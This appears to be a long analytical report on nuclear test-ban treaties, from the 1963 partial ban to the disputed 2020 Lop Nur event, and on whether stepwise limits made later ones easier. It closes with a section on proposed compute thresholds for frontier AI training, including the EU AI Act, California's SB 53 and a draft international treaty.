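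Opponents argued that stockpile stewardship, the programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests, was unproven. Its most advanced computers and laser facilities were years from completion, and the treaty had no expiry date. If the methods failed, the United States would have to withdraw from the treaty or keep weapons it did not trust. Six former defence secretaries opposed ratification, including James Schlesinger, who had insisted on the 150-kiloton limit in 1974. Supporters replied that the laboratories had data from more than 1,000 tests and certified the arsenal every year, and that Clinton's safeguards already provided for withdrawal if a critical weapon could not be certified. This time the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty.

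The two sides also disagreed about verification. Opponents said no network could detect very small explosions, or somewhat larger ones muffled in a cavity, so the United States would keep to a zero limit that others could evade. Supporters pointed out that American intelligence had to look for foreign tests with or without a treaty. Ratification would add stations in places the United States could not otherwise reach, and a right to request inspections.

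Much of this depended on how useful a very small test is. If such tests teach designers little, a country gains little by cheating and the United States loses little by giving them up. According to a 2012 National Academies report, as summarised by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve the implosion that sets off a warhead, and prove compact weapons. The opponents were therefore right that cheating could be useful, though it would not let a country prove a modern high-yield warhead at full strength.

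Their argument about reliability has held up less well. The same National Academies study concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests if it paid for the necessary work, and the country has now done so for 34 years. No president has asked the Senate to vote on the treaty again.

### An organisation that is still preparing

The states that signed the treaty set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to get the treaty's monitoring system ready before it entered into force. The signatories fund the commission, which has its own staff in Vienna. It makes agreements with the countries that host stations, certifies the equipment and distributes the data. None of this required the treaty to be in force, because governments can agree to build and share seismometers without it. The United States and China belong to the commission although they have not ratified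 the treaty.

The monitoring system now works better than its designers planned. They wanted it to detect a 1,000-tonne explosion anywhere in the world, and Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, puts its current threshold at 500 tonnes. In an interview with Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, he says he expects the threshold to fall further but that it will never reach zero. The network can detect smaller explosions in some places. Near a former test site, analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. Liang cites an estimate by two experts at the Livermore laboratory's Center for Global Security Research that this might reveal underground tests of a few tonnes or less.

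The treaty has three other ways to deal with smaller explosions: voluntary confidence-building measures, formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections. An inspection would need approval from 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, which will not exist until the treaty enters into force. Until then, the commission can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, ran a mock inspection in Namibia. Organisers planted evidence for one team to find, while others played the inspected government and the governments that had requested the inspection.

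### What the network heard from North Korea

India and Pakistan each tested on two days in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. If explosions set off together count as one test, that makes ten tests in 30 years. The average before 1996 was about 40 a year.

In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said the network detected all six North Korean tests. The first, in October 2006, was very small, with a magnitude of about 4.1, and the network was only partly built at the time. The last, at magnitude 6.1, was about a hundred times stronger on the seismic scale. Analysts needed to detect radioactive gas to confirm that an explosion was nuclear. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the February 2013 test. Analysts got no such confirmation after other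 tests.

This is good evidence that the network can detect an ordinary test, but weaker evidence that it can detect a hidden one, because North Korea announced its tests and wanted other governments to believe it. Nobody knows how well the network would have done against a state that tested a small device in a large underground cavity.

### Russia withdraws its ratification

In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the 1996 treaty. The official reason, according to Kommersant, was to put Russia in the same position as the United States. The first Trump administration had said it would not seek ratification. Russia kept its signature and promised not to test unless the United States did.

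Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in November 2023 had little practical effect. The treaty was not in force and could not have entered into force until eight other states ratified it. Russia also continued its part in monitoring: it hosts 32 of the network's planned 337 facilities, finished the last of its 32 a month after the withdrawal, and still sends their data to Vienna.

As with the TTBT before 1990, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers said that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose, and the UN Security Council noted their statement in Resolution 2310. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint appeal by campaign groups, concludes that every signatory is bound not to test. This is probably right, but the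 duty ends if a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. An American government that wanted to test could argue that the United States made this clear when it announced that it would not seek ratification. Others could answer that the announcement left open the possibility of joining later. No court has had to settle the point.

### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He did not make clear what kind of test he meant. Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these tested delivery systems and were not nuclear explosions. The Pentagon routinely tests missiles, while the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads.

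His officials did not clear this up. On the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) recount that Vice President Vance said an arsenal sometimes has to be tested to make sure it works, and that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, spoke of "resuming testing" with the Department of Energy. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, then said that people in Nevada need not worry about seeing a "mushroom cloud", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). He was describing subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. The United States was already doing these, and the CTBT allows them.

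Putin responded on 5 November by ordering officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations, but he did not order a test. Comănescu reports that a year later Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian envoy who called on all nuclear powers to keep their moratoria, also said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Geneva conference that Trump's phrase "an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria (DiNanno 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said Russia had carried out "supercritical"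 tests, in which a chain reaction grows by itself. He also said China had conducted nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

Both governments denied the charges. China's foreign ministry told AFP that they were "outright lies" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing (*'Outright lies': China denies US allegations of secret nuclear tests*, 2026).

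### A tremor near Lop Nur

The public evidence against China is a faint seismic signal. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion.

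Floyd had stated on 6 February that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this as a refutation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the statement could not rule out a test below the network's detection threshold. After Yeaw gave the time of the tremor, Floyd (2026) issued a second, more careful statement. He said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and the data were not enough to establish their cause. The positions he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a single explosion well. However, location estimates for such weak events can be far off, so this is not strong evidence against the American account.

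NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. The compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion, but some earthquakes can look the same, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR neither confirmed nor ruled out a test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images.

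Ben Dando of NORSAR estimated that an explosion of this magnitude, packed tightly into rock, would have yielded perhaps tens of tonnes. It could have been much bigger in a cavity, which muffles the seismic signal, an effect called decoupling. The National Academies' 2012 report put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur, and up to 70 in salt. A signal that looked like 10 tonnes could then have come from 200 to 400 tonnes, which matches the yields DiNanno mentioned but does not show that anyone dug a cavity. The same report warned that a government planning such a test could not be sure how much the cavity would muffle the signal.

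Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 by matching weak signals against records of earlier events. The official bulletin listed one event in the area for those three days. The search found 30, most of them at times of day that suggest mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these automatic detections, but they suggest that a single faint signal is not suspicious in itself.

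An inspection might have settled the matter in 2020. By the time the United States made its accusation public, more than five years later, the short-lived gases that inspectors look for would have decayed. Argon-37, one of the most useful, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. Inspectors could still have drilled for longer-lived debris, but they would have needed to know where to drill. If the treaty had been in force, the American government would have had to request an inspection quickly and share enough of its evidence to persuade 30 members of the council.

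### From a Nevada tunnel to Shenzhen

The United States has not resumed explosive nuclear testing. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, described the experiment as non-nuclear. Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment*, reports that it was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions like the one alleged at Lop Nur. The team also used radioactive tracers, according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*. Such tracers can show how gas from an explosion moves. The agency presented the experiment as a message to rivals, but the research predates the dispute, since NNSA (2023) had announced a similar explosion in the same tunnel.

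Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and has long campaigned for the treaty, said in a September speech, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year but was still exploring its options. He also recalled a 2023 proposal that would not need the treaty to be in force. Jill Hruby, then head of the American warhead agency, had suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors to confirm that there was no chain reaction. That would directly address the disputed range of yields, but only for experiments a government chose to declare. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits in October 2026.

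Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention testing. China had asked the five powers in February to renew their commitment to a moratorium, and three of them could easily have done so in Shenzhen. The dialogue is still something of an advance, because China had resisted joining nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. The next day Trump said that China was building weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace and would catch up within ten years, according to Tang (2026), in *China’s nuclear buildup is ‘hot and heavy,’ Trump says*.

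Other forums have offered less. The NPT's review conference failed in the spring. The parties to a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, including tests, opened their first review conference in New York on 30 November. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend.

### Treaty, norm or lack of need?

The table compares the countries that have openly tested. The totals for the first five are SIPRI's figures plus the last French and Chinese tests.

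| | Declared or known tests | Last one | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 | Signed |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1990 | Signed; ratification withdrawn |
| France | 210 | 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |

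No signatory has openly tested since signing the treaty, but this partly reflects who signed rather than the treaty's effect. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed, and governments that still wanted to test stayed out.

The United States' large archive of test data better explains its restraint. It has less to learn from another explosion than its rivals do, and experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said new American tests would give other countries a chance to catch up. The same reasoning probably applies to Russia, with its 715 tests. It does not apply to India and Pakistan, which have conducted only a handful of tests and could learn a great deal from more. Yet both have kept to moratoria since 1998 without signing the CTBT, and in a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999 each undertook to continue its own. Political penalties are a more likely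 reason for their restraint. Both faced sanctions after their tests, and India's promise to keep its moratorium helped it win access to foreign nuclear trade in 2008. North Korea kept testing for 11 years despite similar penalties, so the norm has not restrained every country.

China is the hardest case because it has only 45 past tests to draw on and is expanding its arsenal, which the Pentagon estimates will grow from about 600 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that China might want to test low-yield weapons or new warheads for hypersonic weapons. He also noted at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. If China has not tested, something other than a lack of need is holding it back. DiNanno says it has tested, and that it hid the explosions because it knew they broke its commitments. Even if he is right,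 the ban would have kept Chinese tests small and infrequent enough to hide, which is a real limit on a country designing new warheads.

Each government's restraint also depends on the others'. Russia says it will test if the United States does, and Floyd warns of a "domino effect". This makes the American decision the most important one, and it means a false accusation could do nearly as much damage as a real test. If the treaty were in force, an accused government could show inspectors that it had not tested. In 2026, China could do this only by inviting inspectors itself. A president could still decide to test under a treaty in force, because any party can withdraw to protect its supreme interests.

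## Did each step make the next one easier?

The earlier test-ban treaties shaped parts of the later ones, but they rarely explain why governments agreed when they did. The earlier treaties also gave opponents of a complete ban promises and arguments that they used for decades.

### Three explanations

According to the stepping-stone explanation, each treaty helped produce the next because governments learned to trust each other, tried out verification methods, made legal promises that others could hold them to, and set up institutions that kept working. If this is right, we should find that later negotiators relied on what earlier treaties had produced, and that officials who had opposed a limit became less opposed after living with it.

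Alternatively, each treaty may have made the next one harder. A partial ban could reduce public pressure by ending the tests that people hated most. Laboratories could switch to whatever kinds of test stayed legal, which is called substitution. Presidents could win support for a treaty by making promises to people who wanted to keep testing. If so, we would expect protest to fall soon after a treaty, permitted testing to grow, and opponents to cite the old bargain against any new one.

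Outside events may instead have driven the whole sequence. Crises, elections and changes of leader made governments willing to agree at some times and not at others, and limits on testing came along with agreements on other subjects. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hot line agreement, which set up a direct link between their capitals, less than seven weeks before the LTBT. Historians have generally treated the LTBT as part of an American effort to widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, though a University of Chicago thesis (Wang 2020) disputes this. If outside events were decisive, each treaty would have come at about the same time without its predecessor.

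All of these could be partly right. A change of leader might create a chance to negotiate, earlier technical work might determine what goes into the treaty text, and an earlier bargain might have made the wait longer.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The best-known theory of how small steps build trust came from the American psychologist Charles Osgood. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he described the arms race as a cycle in which each side's threats provoked threats from the other. Negotiation did not break the cycle, because each side waited for the other to concede first. Osgood proposed that one side start making small concessions without waiting for a deal. He called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

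Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his six rules, which in short are:

- take more risk only as the opponent reciprocates;
- vary the initiatives, so that they include science, culture and trade as well as weapons;
- choose ones the opponent cannot predict;
- sincerely intend to reduce tension;
- announce each one publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response;
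- continue for a considerable time, even if there is no immediate response or there is trouble elsewhere.

Each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the other side that something had changed. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of a talk to a student disarmament group, gives two of Osgood's examples. The United States could make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first, or withdraw from some foreign bases.

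Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of July 1955 was the kind of conditional offer Osgood wanted to avoid. Eisenhower offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph the United States if American aircraft could do the same over the Soviet Union. According to CNA, the Soviet government rejected the idea two weeks later. Under GRIT, the United States would have made a concession before asking for anything in return.

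The test-ban treaties fit this theory only loosely. Osgood wanted a steady series of unilateral steps in many fields, whereas the treaties were bargains about one subject. There was also a gap of 11 years between the LTBT and the TTBT. The safeguards that Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs in 1963 were also hard to reconcile with the rule about sincerity, because they committed him to an aggressive programme of underground tests.

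### Etzioni and the summer of 1963

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Kennedy had tested something like Osgood's idea. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, he traced a series of reciprocal moves beginning with the American University speech of 10 June 1963. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and the hot line agreement followed on 20 June. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), a post by the arms control scholar Matthew Bunn, adds reciprocal cuts in military budgets, the production of bomb material and troops in Central Europe.

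By autumn the exchange had slowed. Etzioni gave several reasons: officials in Washington felt public hopes were too high, West Germany objected, and an election year was coming. The Soviet government had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so the United States had to respond or spoil the mood. On this reading, reciprocation worked, and the American government stopped because it was losing control of the process. Bunn thinks Etzioni ended his account too early and missed further initiatives under President Johnson.

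It is unclear whether anyone was conducting an experiment. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Both could be true, since Kennedy could have known the book without adopting its programme, but Bundy was much better placed than Bunn to know what the White House had planned.

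Reciprocation could still have worked without a plan. The harder problem for Etzioni is that the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's quarrel with China also favored an agreement. Kennedy also gave up little by pledging not to test in the atmosphere, because the Soviet Union had not tested there since December 1962. In the summer of 1963, a quick agreement followed a conciliatory speech, but one case with this many causes cannot show how much the speech contributed.

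Trust does not seem to have carried over to larger questions either. In The New York Review of Books (1970), the journalist I. F. Stone called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and the LTBT the outstanding example. He thought talks on limiting missiles, which had only recently begun, could and should have started in 1963.

### Why shallow treaties are easy to keep

Governments kept to most of the test-ban limits, but this does not show that they were ready for stricter ones, because governments choose treaties they expect to be able to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They accepted the finding but argued that judging treaties by compliance is like judging school orchestras by their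 mistakes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may play as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier pieces.

To allow for this, they define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits but also a stronger temptation to cheat. Suppose a state that cheats gains G before the others notice. They then stop cooperating for T periods, and in each of those periods the cheat loses B, its usual benefit from the treaty. If δ is the value it places on the next period relative to this one, the treaty holds when

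G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and δ is 0.95. The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for a permanent one. A two-period punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

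The obvious punishment for breaking a test ban is that other countries resume testing, as the United States did in 1961 within two weeks of the Soviet Union resuming. How much each treaty required countries to change depends on the baseline. The LTBT required a large change from the heavy open-air testing of 1961 and 1962, but little change from July 1963, when neither superpower was testing in the open air. The TTBT required little because both sides had already tested the large warheads they expected to need. The CTBT required little of the five nuclear powers when they signed it, since all of them had stopped testing, but it has probably become more of a constraint on China as its arsenal has grown.

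Both superpowers broadly observed a 150-kiloton limit from 1976, but that is little evidence of whether they would have observed a limit of zero. Downs and colleagues find that cooperation deepened over time in some areas, mainly trade and European integration, but enforcement grew stronger there too.

The main weakness of their theory is that nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. They admit that their estimates of depth are crude. They also have to explain several deep arms agreements with little enforcement, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and the one that cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. They answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline. This is a reasonable explanation for the warhead cuts of 1991, but it works less well for the missile treaty, which Reagan and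 Gorbachev signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended.

### Does it help to start with a few members?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states seeking deep cooperation can set demanding rules first and admit others later. If everyone negotiates at the start, the least willing states can keep the rules weak. However, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later study of world trade agreements, argues that a body that works by consensus may become less effective as it gains members.

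Gilligan (2004) objects that some of the most successful institutions did not grow in this selective way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, let former colonies join easily, and in 1948 it admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members. Careful admission therefore cannot explain the success of these institutions.

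The test-ban treaties provide little evidence about the idea, because no small group used an early treaty to set demanding rules and then brought others in. The LTBT was open to everyone from the start, and the TTBT never admitted anyone beyond its first two members. Carter's three-power treaty would have come closest if the talks had succeeded. The CTBT did the opposite by giving each of 44 states a veto over its entry into force.

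### From 1963 to 1974

The best argument that the LTBT helped the TTBT is that a cap on underground tests would have achieved little if either side could still have set off a megaton device in the air. The LTBT had already banned atmospheric tests, and both governments had grown used to checking compliance with their own instruments, which the TTBT also relied on.

However, no further limit on the size or number of tests followed the LTBT for 11 years. Testing faded as a public issue once it went underground, and *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, begins in 1963. Soviet testing had moved underground, and Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs in writing that American tests would continue.

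Agreement came in 1974 because Nixon and Brezhnev needed something to sign at a summit, not for any of these reasons. The limit was 150 kilotons largely because of what the Pentagon wanted.

Without the LTBT, the two leaders might still have agreed on a threshold. Eisenhower had proposed one in 1960, together with a ban on tests in the air and under water, and a summit in 1974 could have revived the package. The LTBT therefore probably did not bring a limit on underground tests any closer. It did secure the end of American and Soviet open-air tests without a wait for such a package, which was a large gain if the alternative was another round of tests like that of 1961 and 1962.

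### From 1974–76 to 1990

The TTBT and the PNET, signed in the 1970s, entered into force in 1990 with new verification protocols, so signing and entry into force are linked simply because they involve the same treaties. It is less obvious that signing the treaties made it easier to admit inspectors or to stop testing.

The PNET, with its rules for foreign observers, is the best evidence that each step made the next one easier. The unratified treaties also gave Reagan and Gorbachev a subject both were willing to negotiate in 1986. The joint experiments of 1988 came directly out of those talks.

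But the TTBT also produced years of accusations of Soviet cheating, and the Reagan administration used the need to repair the treaty's verification as a reason to put off talks on a complete ban. Ifft finds it bizarre that both sides observed the cap from 1976 without the exchange of data that everyone had agreed was essential for monitoring it. Their 14 years of observing an imperfectly verified limit undercut the administration's reason for delay, because better measurement was evidently not what they needed most to keep the limit.

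Officials who opposed a ban also did not become more open to one as they gained experience with the limit. The Bush administration was still putting off further steps in 1990.

Gorbachev's arrival explains the change of 1986 to 1990 better than anything in the treaties. He let private American seismologists into the country before official talks on verification began. His 19-month halt to testing also looks like the kind of initiative Osgood recommended, since he announced it publicly and invited the United States to join. RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* asks whether the arms control agreements of the late 1980s happened because of his unilateral actions or in spite of them. On testing, at least, he did not get the response he wanted during the halt, because the United States kept testing.

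Without the TTBT or PNET, Reagan would have had to find another answer to Gorbachev's campaign for a complete ban. He might have proposed a different partial measure or simply refused, since his administration would have wanted to keep testing anyway. Very large underground tests could have continued after 1976. The joint experiments would probably not have happened, because their purpose was to measure yields against a limit. Testing would still have ended at about the same time, since the protests in Kazakhstan and the votes in Congress had other causes.

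Ifft concludes that supporters and opponents of testing were both partly right to distrust the TTBT. For 1976 to 1990, there is more evidence that the treaty delayed a complete ban than that it led towards one.

### From 1990 to 1996

The 1990 protocols made little identifiable contribution to the CTBT, whose seismic network came from the Group of Scientific Experts. Foreign teams had by then worked at the main American and Soviet test sites, which may have made on-site inspections seem less alarming. Records of negotiators citing that experience would make the case for this effect much stronger.

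The link from the LTBT to the CTBT through the NPT is better documented, because states without nuclear weapons used the promise made in 1963 to press for a comprehensive ban before the 1995 decision on extending the NPT. But in 1990, American diplomats had used the idea of gradual limits to resist the same demand.

The national decisions to stop testing before the negotiations opened mattered more than either link. They reduced the temptation to break an agreement, and Downs and colleagues expect a deep agreement to need little enforcement when that temptation has fallen.

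If the two treaties of the 1970s had never entered into force, the CTBT would probably have looked much the same. The absence of the experts' group would have mattered more. Governments could still have designed a monitoring network, but they would have started in 1994 without a tested model, and a delay of even a few years might have kept some of the most important countries from signing. India tested less than two years after the treaty opened for signature, and the American Senate rejected it in 1999.

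### What if Kennedy had held out for a complete ban?

No complete test ban was on offer in July 1963, though critics of the LTBT sometimes imply that refusing it would have kept up the pressure until governments banned all tests. According to Goodby, a former American diplomat, Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to seek a complete ban, so he had already been trying for more than two years. Khrushchev then ruled out even one inspection, and the Joint Chiefs opposed a complete ban without inspections.

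A complete ban a few years later is easier to imagine, and that possibility is the best argument for holding out. Without a treaty, the superpowers might have gone back to testing in the open air, and the increased fallout would have led to more protest. Such protest had helped bring about the 1958 moratorium, which covered underground tests too.

Without the limited treaty, a comprehensive ban would have required four things. Protesters would have had to stay active as the Vietnam War took over American politics. Both governments would have had to resist the easier option of moving their tests underground without a treaty, as France did after 1974. They would also have had to settle their dispute over inspections, and an American president would have had to win over or defeat the Joint Chiefs. If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be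 1 in 16. They were not independent, and the true chance may have been higher because strong protest would have helped with the others. But the last two probably each had less than an even chance.

The leaders who wanted an agreement also had little time left in power. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, the same week that China tested its first bomb in the open air. That test would have given both superpowers an argument against stopping their own.

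Refusing the LTBT would therefore most likely have meant no treaty for some years. Kennedy's conditional pledge might have kept American tests out of the atmosphere for a while, but a similar pause had already collapsed once. The LTBT reduced the chance of an early complete ban, but that chance was already small, and ending most fallout was worth the reduction.

Kennedy may have promised more than he needed to in order to get the treaty through the Senate, which approved it with 14 votes more than the required two-thirds. Some of those votes depended on the safeguards, so he could not necessarily have done without them, but the margin suggests that he could have made a less sweeping promise on underground tests. The three governments could also have set a date for resuming talks on a complete ban. That would have required little of them and given the ban's supporters something firmer to cite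 than a preamble.

### How strong is the evidence for each link?

| Link | Mechanism | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 to 1974 | Helped: closed other environments, so an underground cap was worth having | The way the two limits fit together | Moderate |
| 1963 to 1974 | Hindered: less public pressure | Testing faded as a public issue, though Vietnam may also explain this | Moderate |
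| 1963 to 1974 | Hindered: substitution and promises to the military | Growth of Soviet underground tests; the 1963 safeguards | Strong that it happened, moderate that it delayed a wider ban |
| 1963 to 1974 | Outside events: the 1974 summit | Five-week negotiation; limit settled by the leaders | Strong |
| 1974–76 to 1990 | Helped: practice with observers and measurement | PNET rules; joint experiments of 1988 | Moderate |
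| 1974–76 to 1990 | Hindered: repairing the TTBT replaced talks on a complete ban | Reagan's offer of 1986; Bush's position in 1990 | Strong |
| 1974–76 to 1990 | Outside events: Gorbachev | Private seismic stations in 1986, before official talks | Strong |
| 1990 to 1996 | Helped: experience with the new protocols | Foreign teams at test sites, but little trace in the CTBT | Weak |
| 1990 to 1996 | Hindered: gradual limits as a reason to wait | American position at the 1990 NPT conference | Moderate, but short-lived |
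| 1990 to 1996 | Outside events: national halts to testing | Decisions in Moscow, Paris and Washington before talks began | Strong |
| 1963 to 1996 | Helped: a legal promise repeated in the NPT | Bargaining before the 1995 extension | Strong that diplomats used it, moderate that it changed the result |

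## What stepwise limits on frontier AI have been proposed?

The most detailed proposals for limiting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would cap the amount of computing used to train a model. They would start with a strict cap and raise it as AI became safer. The test bans instead started with narrow limits and became stricter. Governments have agreed on much less than these proposals. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and "joint guardrails" whose content they had not published.

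### Why count computing?

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computer chips adjust these numbers again and again to fit a huge body of text and other data. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the whole process is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate:

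training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but they would have to predict its capabilities before it was trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can do this confidently. Compute is more practical to limit because developers have to plan how many chips to use and for how long, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

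Compute is still an imperfect stand-in for capability, because better training methods also improve models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Two laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic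 risks.

Neither law bans training runs above a certain size. If legislators set a reporting threshold too low, some developers of harmless models have to file reports. A ban with too low a threshold would block those models altogether, and one with too high a threshold would allow a dangerous model.

### A strict limit from the start

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The table compares the treaty's thresholds with those in the two laws. The last column shows how long a run would take on 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, based on Scher and colleagues'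 assumptions about speed.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | About a week |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | About 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on training new models | About 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: duties | About 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53: duties | About 200 years |

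A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to submit its code, its data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could allow only training methods on an approved list. This resembles the TTBT's 1990 rules, which let inspectors attend tests above 35 kilotons and banned those above 150, except that the inspectors of training runs could also refuse permission.

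The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not realistically stop people from using these models, but without a separate limit, a developer could also keep training one of them, a form of substitution.

The drafters chose a compute limit below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters argue that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and that once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of others. The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 was also below the largest tests at the time, but the Pentagon had insisted on a figure that would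 interfere little with its plans.

The treaty would allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, some of them above the 10^24 limit. Officials would then have to judge the purpose of a large training run. The PNET avoided this problem by applying the same cap to peaceful explosions and weapon tests.

The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's executive council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds. Either government could veto raising or lowering them, even though lower thresholds might become necessary as training methods improved. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

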